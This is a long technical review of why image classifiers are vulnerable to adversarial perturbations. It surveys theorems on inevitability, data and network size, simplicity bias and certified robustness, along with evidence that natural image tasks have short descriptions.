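Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volumes of real image classes. They drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary most. For food photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the average class had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁴. This implies a density so high that the theorem guarantees nothing until ε exceeds 28. A distance of 27.7 is already enough to turn any picture of that size plain grey, so the theorem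 shows only that a classifier can be fooled by changes large enough to erase the picture.

These estimates are rough. Each class had only 500 original photographs, and the researchers made the rest by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them, so the boxes may be too small. But even if the true volumes were 10⁵⁰⁰ times larger, the theorem would still need changes of about 21.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption. They suppose that a smooth function generates every image from a list of *d* independent random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. If the function has a Lipschitz constant L and no class contains more than half of the images, then

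share of images within η of another label ≥ 1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √*d*. So when L is 1 and *d* is 10,000, a change of 2% of that length fools any classifier on most images.

The researchers trained an image generator with *d* = 100 on CIFAR-10 and calculated the limit on robustness. For the most fragile quarter of images, no classifier can withstand every change of 10% of the image's length. On that quarter, changes of 0.02% fooled an ordinary network, and changes of 0.2% fooled one trained against attacks. The limit therefore allows classifiers 50 times as robust as the better of these networks, so it doesn't explain why they are fragile.

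Fawzi and colleagues also prove that one can modify any classifier so that fooling it takes a change at least half as large as the smallest change from one generated image to another with a different label. The modified classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator could produce and then applies the original classifier, so its labels for generated images stay the same. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was about 20 times easier to fool with arbitrary changes than with changes that led to another generated image, so this modification could in principle make it about ten times as robust.

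Their limit holds for any classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes don't fool people, natural images can't come from a smooth function of very many random numbers. This conclusion doesn't follow if each class has its own generating function. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) likewise objects that the theorem requires images of different classes to come from similar lists of random numbers, which may not be true of real photographs.

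A third group of theorems extends Gilmer and colleagues' result about spheres. These theorems show that most inputs lie close to an error for any data that are spread out in the right way. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) used the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to estimate how much this effect limits robustness. In most settings, the best robust networks did far worse than the estimated limit allows. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reviews this work and adds that such limits also depend on the labels, which the earlier estimates ignored.

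### Reconciling the theorems

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain how both sets of theorems can be true. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all of at least one class's probability lies in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition alone isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same small volume. But if each class also has little probability near the others, a robust classifier does exist. This result relaxes the separation theorem's assumption by allowing a few close pairs of points from different classes.

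In one of their examples, the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the classes even touch. The first class surrounds a point P, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut separates the classes accurately, and a change of 0.005 flips only about 5% of the first class. In high dimensions, almost none of the second class is close enough to the cut to flip. The inevitability theorem gives no limit here because the first class has infinite density at P.

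Measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that real image classes meet the condition on volume. As the researchers point out, checking whether the classes are also far enough apart is generally intractable for whole distributions, so the evidence for separation still comes from finite collections of images.

### Whether higher resolution makes stability harder

A larger picture can be as easy to classify robustly as a smaller one, although the inevitability theorems might suggest otherwise. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* tests this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling a picture's width this way exactly doubles the Euclidean change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the paper attributes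 to weak training. Networks trained on adversarial examples showed the predicted doubling.

The same paper offers some support for the idea that complex tasks are less stable. CIFAR-10 pictures and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have nearly the same number of dimensions, but networks were much easier to fool on CIFAR-10, even after training against attacks. The paper suggests that photographs are more varied and spread out than digits, and that this lowers the limit on robustness for every classifier. That may be true, but the networks may also have been easier to fool because CIFAR-10 is harder to learn, and comparing trained networks can't distinguish the two explanations.

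Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how easily image classifiers are fooled on real photographs at several resolutions. For a vegetable seed classifier built on CLIP, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of pictures fell from 1.7 millionths to 0.17 millionths as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels wide. Most of the other networks also became easier to fool, and the researchers leave open whether the data or the networks are the cause.

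This decline isn't inherent to the task. A classifier for large pictures can shrink them by averaging blocks of pixels, then apply a classifier for small pictures. The combined classifier is as accurate as the small-picture classifier is on the shrunken pictures. It is also at least as hard to fool, because averaging never increases the mean squared change.

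## What a smooth solution costs and why training misses it

An accurate and stable classifier exists for photographs like those in the benchmarks, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Such a classifier may need too long a program, too much data, too large a network or too much computing time, or training may miss one that is within these limits.

### A robust rule can be longer than a fragile one

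In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Preetum Nakkiran constructs two tasks on which every robust classifier is more complicated than some accurate but fragile one. In one task, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and each entry matches the label with probability 0.51. If the list has 40,000 entries and the label is +1, the sum of the entries averages 800, with a standard deviation of 200. A classifier that outputs the sign of the sum is wrong only if the sum falls four standard deviations below its average, which happens about three times in 100,000.

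An adversary who can change every number by one half can shift the sum by 20,000, so this classifier fails on practically every input. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by only about 58. Rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding fixes this. A +1 that the adversary lowered to 0.5 goes back to +1, so the sum is the same as before the attack.

Accuracy and robustness conflict for classifiers that use weighted sums without rounding. A classifier that uses one number withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time, and one that adds up more numbers is more accurate but easier to fool. The task itself doesn't force this choice, though someone who had tried only weighted sums might conclude that it does. The robust solution takes one more line of code, and it can still be smooth if the classifier replaces rounding with a ramp that climbs from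 −1 to 1 between −0.5 and 0.5, which has a slope of only 2.

Robustness requires far more complexity in Nakkiran's other task. Each input consists of random bits and one extra number, and the label is a function of the bits that is very hard to compute. The extra number is a small value ε when the label is 1 and zero otherwise, so a fragile classifier can always be right by reading only that number. But an adversary can erase that signal with a change of size ε, which forces a robust classifier to compute the hard function from the bits. If that function assigns a random label to each 100-bit string, describing it takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, bits.

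Nakkiran concedes that such a function is "unlikely to appear in Nature" and suggests a more realistic one that is hard only for networks of a limited size. Even in the extreme case, the robust classifier must be complex but need not be unstable. It can round the bits first, so no change smaller than one half affects its answer.

### How much data robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proposes that robust classifiers need more examples. In its theoretical case, the inputs of each class form a round cloud in *d* dimensions. By Bubeck and colleagues' summary, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one takes on the order of √*d* examples.

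Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a fixed hidden sign for that position, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner can multiply a single training example by its label and use the result as the weights of a sum. This classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time because it adds up 10,000 weak signals. But its weights are mostly noise, and an adversary can exploit every one of them. Changing each number by 0.5 can move the score by about twice its usual size, which is enough to flip the prediction. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of five. The same attack then removes less than 60% of the score, so the prediction doesn't change.

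The researchers also trained networks on subsets of real image datasets and kept the best result at each subset size. The networks needed significantly more images to reach any given accuracy when an adversary could perturb the images.

Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert show in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the gap can be much wider. Their construction resembles Nakkiran's second task. The label is an arbitrary function of some random signs, and one tiny extra number also encodes the label. With 22 signs, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, covers at most 1.2% of them. A robust learner can't rely on the tiny number, so it has to guess the label of every combination it hasn't seen. Averaged over all possible functions, any learner's robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

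Bubeck and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that whenever a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are usually enough to find it. In their theorem, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, though the method in the proof tries every candidate and so may take exponentially long. Schmidt and colleagues' problem has at most 2ᵈ candidates, so a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough. Prach and Lampert's problem has one candidate for every way of labelling 4.2 million combinations, so the logarithm is in the millions.

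The two results agree if we read that logarithm as a description length, since picking one of 2ᴷ candidates takes K bits. Learning a robust function, such as one that recognizes pandas, takes an enormous amount of data if specifying the function takes an enormous number of bits, but a moderate amount if it has a short description.

Prach and Lampert looked for a similar mixture of strong and faint patterns in CIFAR-10. They sorted the 3,072 directions of picture space by how much the pictures vary along them. Removing the top 512 directions left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on what remained got about 85% of test pictures right. The top 16 directions contain about 72% of the variance, and a network trained on those alone could fit over 99% of its training pictures but got only 43% of test pictures right.

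The researchers then kept the top 16 directions and everything after the first 512, leaving out the middle. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these pictures, but robust accuracy was only 35%. So CIFAR-10 contains faint patterns that help an ordinary classifier but that a robust one cannot use. Because the experiment removed the middle directions, which a robust classifier could otherwise have used, it shows more about the mechanism than about the difficulty of real photographs.

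### Network size and computing time

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a smooth model must be large if it fits noisy data too closely. Suppose there are *n* training examples in *d* dimensions, with labels that are partly random, and a model with *p* parameters fits them better than the noise should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant obeys

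L ≥ √(nd/p)

For CIFAR-10, *nd* is about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of order 10, and reaching order 1 would take about a hundred times as many parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at most inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The chance that a single function matches is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if *p* is at least about nd/L².

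This requirement comes from memorizing noise, which isn't necessary for the task. Bubeck and Sellke point out that without noise a small, smooth and perfectly accurate classifier could exist, and that stopping training once the fit reaches the noise level might avoid the requirement. The law also assumes that inputs are spread out in a particular way. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for other distributions a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions, including one to the error measures commonly used in classification.

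Bubeck and Sellke also offer what they call a highly speculative estimate for real images, replacing the number of pixels with a much smaller effective dimension. For MNIST, the law then predicts that robust networks need 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had at most about a billion. If they are right, some networks are fragile because they are too small. Yao's argument, by contrast, limits how large a safe network can be.

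The law concerns the fit to training data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network with roughly *nd* parameters can robustly classify any *n* training examples whose classes are well separated. They also prove that on some tasks, robustness on new inputs requires a number of parameters exponential in *d*, even when a flat cut separates the classes. In these tasks, each input is a grid point shifted very slightly to one side of the cut, and an arbitrary labelling determines which side. An attack can erase the shift, so a robust network has to store the labels of most of the grid. With ten positions in each direction, the grid has 10ᵈ⁻¹ points.

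If the data lie on a surface with only *k* dimensions, a network of size exponential in *k* is enough, and Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 dimensions for MNIST. They conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new images because of limited network size, not the training algorithms. Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that size isn't the main obstacle at present. Their networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 fitted the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but did much worse on test images. They acknowledge that fitting the whole distribution might still take a larger network than fitting a sample.

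Nakkiran's result on running time, Prach and Lampert's on data, and Li and colleagues' on network size all use an arbitrary labelling that a faint clue reveals. All three therefore depend on the assumption that no short rule predicts the label once the clue is gone. This looks doubtful for photographs, because people ignore the faint clues and still easily name the animal in the picture.

Bubeck and colleagues hide the robust rule in another way in their task for learners that rely on averages over the data. They draw inputs from a bell curve in every direction except a few, chosen at random. Along those few, the two classes have distributions that are far apart but have almost the same averages as the bell curve, so these learners can't find the special directions efficiently. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018),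 extends the result beyond such learners by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. Its task has a classifier that withstands changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but no efficient algorithm can learn it. Both tasks were designed to hide their structure, much as encryption does, and there is no obvious reason why the structure in photographs of animals would be hidden in the same way.

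### Why training returns fragile functions

Goodfellow and colleagues blame networks' instability on designs that make them easy to train. Units such as ReLUs respond almost linearly, so the effects of many small pixel changes add up instead of levelling off. To test this, they computed how changing each pixel would affect a network's error, then moved every pixel by the same amount in the direction that would increase it. On MNIST, one such step of size 0.25 raised a network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Unlike a purely linear model, a deep network could in principle keep its output constant around each training picture, but ordinary training doesn't reward this.

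*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between a picture and its adversarial version. The two pictures lay in different linear regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The assumption is therefore false if taken literally. The network may still be approximately linear between the two pictures, since a function made of many flat pieces can be nearly straight overall, and a one-step attack based on the slope does work.

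*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training can fail to find a stable network even when one exists. The proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained in very small steps on examples that point in nearly perpendicular directions. A robust network for such data has one unit for each example, which switches on only near that example. But training favours networks that fit the data with small weights, and these networks rely on directions that many examples share.

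With 2,500 examples of length 100, all at right angles to one another in 10,000 dimensions, the robust network keeps every label under any change of length up to 25. A single weighted sum of the inputs can also classify every example correctly, with much smaller weights overall, if its weights are the total of all the examples, each multiplied by its label. But a change of length 2 is then enough to flip any label. Vardi and colleagues prove that training converges to networks whose labels can be flipped by a perturbation of about this size, and that the same perturbation, added or subtracted, works on every example. The proof requires fewer examples than dimensions, but in their experiments the perturbation also flipped almost every label in much larger datasets.

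Other researchers attribute the fragility to simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions that many think helps networks work on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data with that feature alone. In one dataset, each of 50 features predicted the label perfectly, but one needed a single straight piece and the other 49 needed four each.

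The researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples to find out which features a network used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. Networks also ignored the vehicles in pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, where 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck.

A classifier that used all 50 features would have a much larger margin, because an adversary would have to change many of them at once. The networks relied on the simple feature even when noise made it less accurate than the others, and training on adversarial examples did not correct this. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that natural data behave the same way. Their example is telling white swans from bears, where colour is a simple feature that fails for polar bears and shape is a more complex one that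 works.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously define this bias and show that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) similarly argues that a network trained only to reduce its training error learns features that are easy to fit and ignores complex robust ones.

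In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019), Thesing, Antun and Hansen use the term "false structure" for a pattern that a network learns in place of the real one. They imagine someone learning a foreign word for "fire truck" from photographs in which every fire truck appears with a small blue line. The learner may conclude that the word means "blue line" and answer correctly as long as the line is there. The three researchers conjecture that image classifiers generally learn false structures that predict the label, are simpler than the real pattern, and are unstable.

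In one experiment, each input had two numbers. The label switched between 0 and 1 six times as the first number rose, and the second number was 0.0001 when the label was 1 and zero otherwise. A network learned to use the second number from just seven examples, and it still relied on that number when trained on 5,000. With the second number set to zero throughout, 5,000 examples were too few to learn the real rule, but 10,000 were enough. The real rule was probably hard to learn because of the number of switches. Its description length can't be the reason, because the rule fits in one line of code (divide a constant by the first number, round up, and check whether the result is odd).

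In their other experiment, a network learned to tell horizontal from vertical stripes using 60 pictures in which the vertical ones were brighter by an amount too small to see. It classified new pictures of this kind perfectly. When the researchers reversed the difference in brightness, it got every picture wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues say the same mechanism lies behind their theorem about networks of fixed dimensions. The successful network learns an unstable feature that correlates with the label. They add that neither more data nor training on adversarial examples can fix this unless the network's dimensions also change.

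But the theorem's conditions limit how much it can explain. The number of examples must exceed a constant times the product of the layer widths (each plus one), raised to the power 1.5. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units, as in Gilmer and colleagues' larger network, that is about a billion times the constant. The stable alternative is also guaranteed to withstand only changes of about one over the fourth power of the number of examples, which is 10⁻³⁶ for a billion examples, again ignoring the constant. Photographs are much further apart than that, so the theorem is weak evidence about why networks mislabel them.

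Random noise rarely exposes this fragility. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The median accuracy on test pictures was 95.8%, and attacks worked on about 90% of the pictures. For each vulnerable picture, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to five times the size of the successful attack. Only 2.6% of these pictures changed label even once.

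Sutton and colleagues attribute this to a flat decision boundary close to the picture. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of a random step runs parallel to such a boundary, so the step hardly ever crosses it. But a flat boundary doesn't explain all their results. If the boundary were flat, random perturbations ten times the size of the attack would succeed on roughly one picture in 30,000, but they succeeded on 41%. Either the boundaries curve at that scale or the attacks missed errors much closer to the pictures.

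Adding noise during training doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack still succeeded 86% to 90% of the time against networks trained on noisy digits. Sutton and colleagues found that noisy training left their networks vulnerable and made them much less accurate.

### Fragile because too simple

On several of these accounts, a network is fragile because it has learned something too simple. It relies on a nearly linear response, one easy feature out of 50, or a faint clue it can use instead of learning the real pattern. Yao claims the reverse, that useful functions are complex and that complexity makes them unstable. If Shah and colleagues are right, a network that used more of the differences between pandas and wombats would be harder to fool.

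On Nakkiran's second task, a classifier does have to be complex to be both accurate and robust, and Yao could point to this in reply. But the complex classifier is the stable one there, and an adversary can break the one-line rule. A complexity limit of the kind Yao proposes for safe systems would therefore rule out the robust classifier and still allow the one-line rule.

These accounts don't share a single measure of simplicity. Shah and colleagues count straight pieces, Goodfellow and colleagues focus on linearity, and Vardi and colleagues study a preference for small weights, which they don't call a simplicity bias. Together they support the view that current networks learn fragile functions easily, but only some show that the fragile function has a shorter description than the robust one, and most of the tasks are artificial.

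Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, call a classifier "simple" when it has few labels to choose from, so their results only seem to show the opposite. They trained networks on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 pictures with two to ten labels, then tested them all on whether a picture belonged to one particular class. Networks trained with fewer labels were harder to fool. When the researchers combined ten yes-or-no networks into one classifier, its robust accuracy under Euclidean changes of up to 0.5 was 55.4%, compared with 47.4% for a single network of the same design. With a larger design, the gain was only two points. The function that answers an easier question isn't necessarily simpler, and the combined classifier has more parameters than a single network.

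### Where robust accuracy stands

The oldest defence that still works is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against their one-step attack. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues reported that the best defence for CIFAR-10 still had robust accuracy below 50%, when ordinary accuracy was above 95%. In 2020 an adversarially trained network from Qian and colleagues reached about 43% when an adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack might find more errors.

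Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can instead guarantee that no change to a picture up to a stated size will flip its label, provided the network's margin is large enough. Certified robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly with this guarantee. In the 2025 version of their paper, Prach and Lampert report one design that reaches either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on how they train it, but no version that reaches both. Mouton and colleagues' networks for medical images also lost ordinary accuracy when trained to resist perturbations.

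The guarantee covers Euclidean changes of up to 36/255. Spread evenly over a picture, a change of that size alters each value by about 0.65/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Even under changes this small, for more than a third of test pictures, the network is wrong or the guarantee doesn't rule out an error. The true robust accuracy may be higher, because the guarantee is conservative. The guaranteed accuracy isn't comparable with the adversarial training scores, which are measured under changes up to twelve times as large in Euclidean size.

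Each time Prach and Lampert doubled the number of training images, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about five percentage points, and the trend continued when they added artificially generated images. More computing with the same data helped much less. At five points per doubling, going from 62% to 90% would take roughly fifty times as many images, and probably more, because on MNIST the gains shrank as accuracy approached 100%. Network design seems to matter little, since a large 2024 comparison found that very different networks of this type reached similar robust accuracy.

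People are still much more robust than trained models. Prach and Lampert cite a 2024 study in which Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images only 32 pixels wide, grows with the scale of training. They concluded that matching human performance with existing techniques would take much more computing than training the large language models of the time.

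## Evidence that natural tasks are simple

The proofs that robustness can require an enormous amount of data or an enormous network rely on arbitrary labellings, so they don't apply to naming the animal in a photograph if a fairly short rule can do it. The evidence that natural tasks are simple concerns the inputs, the labels given the inputs, and the trained models. Only the evidence about the labels is directly about the target function.

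### Physical laws and photographs

If each of a million pixels can take 256 values, there are 256^1,000,000 possible pictures, and specifying an arbitrary classifier would require a separate answer for each. Yet networks with a few million weights classify photographs well. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) attributes this partly to physics.

Their argument starts with the inputs. For each label y, they measure how improbable a picture x would be as a picture of that kind:

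H_y(x) = −ln p(x | y)

Physicists call such a function a Hamiltonian. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable label is the one with the lowest value of H_y(x) − ln p(y). If the functions for pandas and wombats are both simple, so is the rule for telling the animals apart.

In physics, Hamiltonians are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4. Many also have locality (things directly affect only their immediate surroundings) and symmetry (the same law holds at every place or time). Suppose a microphone records 1,000 successive air pressures. A polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 variables has 501,501 coefficients. If each reading interacts only with its neighbours, a few thousand remain, and if the law is also the same at every moment, three are enough. Networks can compute such polynomials with few neurons, because four neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

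Requiring low degree is stricter than requiring a short program. A short program can compute parity on 11 bits, but with bits written as +1 and −1, this parity is the product of all 11, so its degree is 11. If the labels of natural tasks depended on polynomials of degree 4 or less, long parities could not be natural tasks.

But Lin and colleagues don't expect low degree everywhere. They warn that a simple distribution generally becomes complicated when some of its variables are hidden. A photograph of an animal leaves out most of the scene's variables, including the animal's three-dimensional shape and the position of the light.

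For pictures, Lin and colleagues rely more on how the world produces them, in a series of steps. In their toy example, one bit decides between cat and dog. That choice sets the probabilities of colours, body shapes and postures, ray tracing turns the animal into a flat image, and further steps move the image and add a background. Each step needs a modest number of parameters, so the whole process has a fairly short description. They prove that an ideal classifier can work backwards through such a process one step at a time.

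The proof doesn't limit how hard each step is to undo. Encryption, for example, consists of simple steps that are infeasible to undo without the key. A short generating process still implies a short description of the labels, because a program could try every possible scene, render it and add up the probabilities. But that program could take longer than the age of the universe to label one image. The argument from physics is therefore a much weaker reason to expect learnable rules than to expect short descriptions. Lin and colleagues also don't measure the complexity of any real labelling, so their argument rests on plausibility.

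### Regularities in the pictures themselves

Measurements of photographs do show strong regularities. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe a study from the 1990s in which Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The strength of the brightness variation at spatial frequency k, where a high k means fine detail, followed a power law:

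S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19

Doubling the frequency divides the strength by about 3.5, whatever the starting frequency. This law implies that the pictures' statistics stay the same when someone zooms in or out. Turning every pixel pure black or pure white changed η only slightly, to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the law by imagining cardboard shapes of many sizes dropped on the ground, each painted a random shade of grey. Brightness stays the same within a shape and jumps at its edge, and the mixture of flat areas and edges looks similar at every scale. Real photographs resemble this because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object.

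The evidence so far concerns the inputs. Very different scenes follow the same law, so it can't be used to tell pandas from wombats. Batterman and Woodward argue that relations between pairs of pixels can show whether two pixels belong to the same object, but that recognizing the object requires relations among three or more pixels. On MNIST's handwritten digits, statistics of pixel triples distinguished the numerals better than statistics of pairs.

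They also conjecture that networks do well on photographs because training favours smooth functions and photographs are smooth. But a photograph is smooth in the sense that its brightness changes slowly from one position to the next, which doesn't determine how fast a classifier's score changes from one picture to another. Suppose someone photographs coins scattered on a table and labels each picture by whether the number of heads is odd. The pictures are as smooth as any others, but the label is a parity, so turning over any single coin changes it.

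Another regularity is that photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. The intrinsic dimension of a collection is the number of variables needed to describe how its members differ. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside. In d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2ᵈ, so in high dimensions a picture's nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance. With T_j as the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

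1/d = average of ln(T_k / T_j) for all j below k

If the nearer neighbours are typically 4% closer than the k-th, d is about 25.

| Collection | Numbers per picture | Estimated dimension | Best accuracy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 99.84% |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 to 19 | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 to 23 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 88.55% |

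The ranges come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours. The method assumes that pictures are evenly spread within small neighbourhoods, which may not be true. To test the method, Pope and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of basenji dogs while varying only 10 of its inputs, and the estimates were close to 10.

They then trained networks to tell generated images of basenjis from generated images of beagles. Raising the images' intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 increased the number of examples the networks needed, but enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels wide barely changed it. On datasets of real images, the number of examples needed also tended to rise with the estimated dimension, though less regularly.

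Low dimension helps, but it isn't enough to make a task easy, because even compressible images can be labelled in complicated ways. A cube in 26 dimensions has 67 million corners, so learning an arbitrary labelling of them would take more examples than ImageNet contains. In the table, CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10, but the best networks did worse on it, presumably because it has 100 categories instead of ten. Batterman and Woodward note that a function can be complicated even on a surface with few dimensions. They also point to networks that memorized random labels for their training data and then failed on new data, although the same networks did well with real labels.

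### Functions built from small parts

A labelling can be simple because it combines many small steps. The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) names locality and this kind of compositionality as the two principles behind deep learning's success. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, precisely define a compositionally sparse function of d variables as one that a chain or tree of simpler functions can compute, where each simpler function depends on only a few variables and the number of these functions grows no faster than a power of d.

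This property concerns how the labels depend on the inputs, and it greatly reduces the size of the network required. To approximate such a function of d variables within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ parameters, while a deep network with the same structure as the function needs about d/ε². With ten variables and an error of 0.1, that is 10 billion parameters compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

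Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. Poggio (2025) gives a version for functions of real numbers, at any fixed precision, in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author. The proof represents the computation as a circuit. Each step depends on only a few stored symbols, so gates with at most three inputs can reproduce it, and a small neural network can replace each gate.

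The theorem covers so many functions that it reveals little about any one of them. Parity on 11 bits can be computed in a chain of ten steps that each combine two bits, so it is compositionally sparse even though it is as sensitive as a function can be. Encryption is compositionally sparse too. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the property doesn't make a function learnable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method that sees only inputs and outputs can learn every function that a small circuit can compute.

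Requiring a function to have a circuit of reasonable size rules out arbitrary labellings of a very large number of inputs, such as Nakkiran's random function of 100 bits. People can name the animal in a photograph in well under a second, which suggests that some circuit of reasonable size can do it. This conclusion is modest, but it distinguishes recognising a panda from the artificial tasks where robustness requires the most extra complexity.

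A function is easier to learn when the data contain information about the intermediate steps of computing it. Danhofer and colleagues argue that any efficiently computable function can be learned if the learner gets training examples for each of the function's small parts. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes a condition for learning without those examples: at each layer, some simple combination of the features found so far must predict the label measurably better than chance. Parity fails this condition at the first step because, over all 11-bit strings, the parity of any ten or fewer bits is uncorrelated with the parity of all 11. Whether photographs meet the condition is an empirical question, but the success of deep networks on them suggests that they do.

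### Compressing the labels

The most direct evidence about labels comes from compressing them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) uses the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it as an upper limit on description length.

They first compressed inputs with a standard tool. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after random shuffling, and a collection of recorded speech shrank to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. The order of the data therefore contains structure. But 8 gigabytes is still a long description, so these data are simple only relative to random data.

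For labels, they used a trained classifier as the compressor. If both sender and receiver have the pictures and the classifier, the sender can encode a label that the classifier gives probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. The total is

description of the labels ≤ sum of log₂(1/p) over all pictures + description of the classifier

plus some small terms. Writing out the ten possible labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures directly takes about 166,000 bits. If a classifier gave every correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels would take only 7,600 bits. The method would then save space if the classifier's own description took less than about 158,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes.

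An ordinary network is far larger than that, so Goldblum and colleagues used a technique that Lotfi and colleagues had published in 2022. Training adjusts only a few thousand numbers, which a fixed random mapping turns into all the network's weights. The numbers are then rounded and compressed. The code for the network and the decoder took about 2.5 kilobytes. With everything counted, the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried compressed to a far smaller size than random labels could.

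A short classifier also comes with a guarantee on new data. If its description takes K bits and it has seen n examples, then with probability 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

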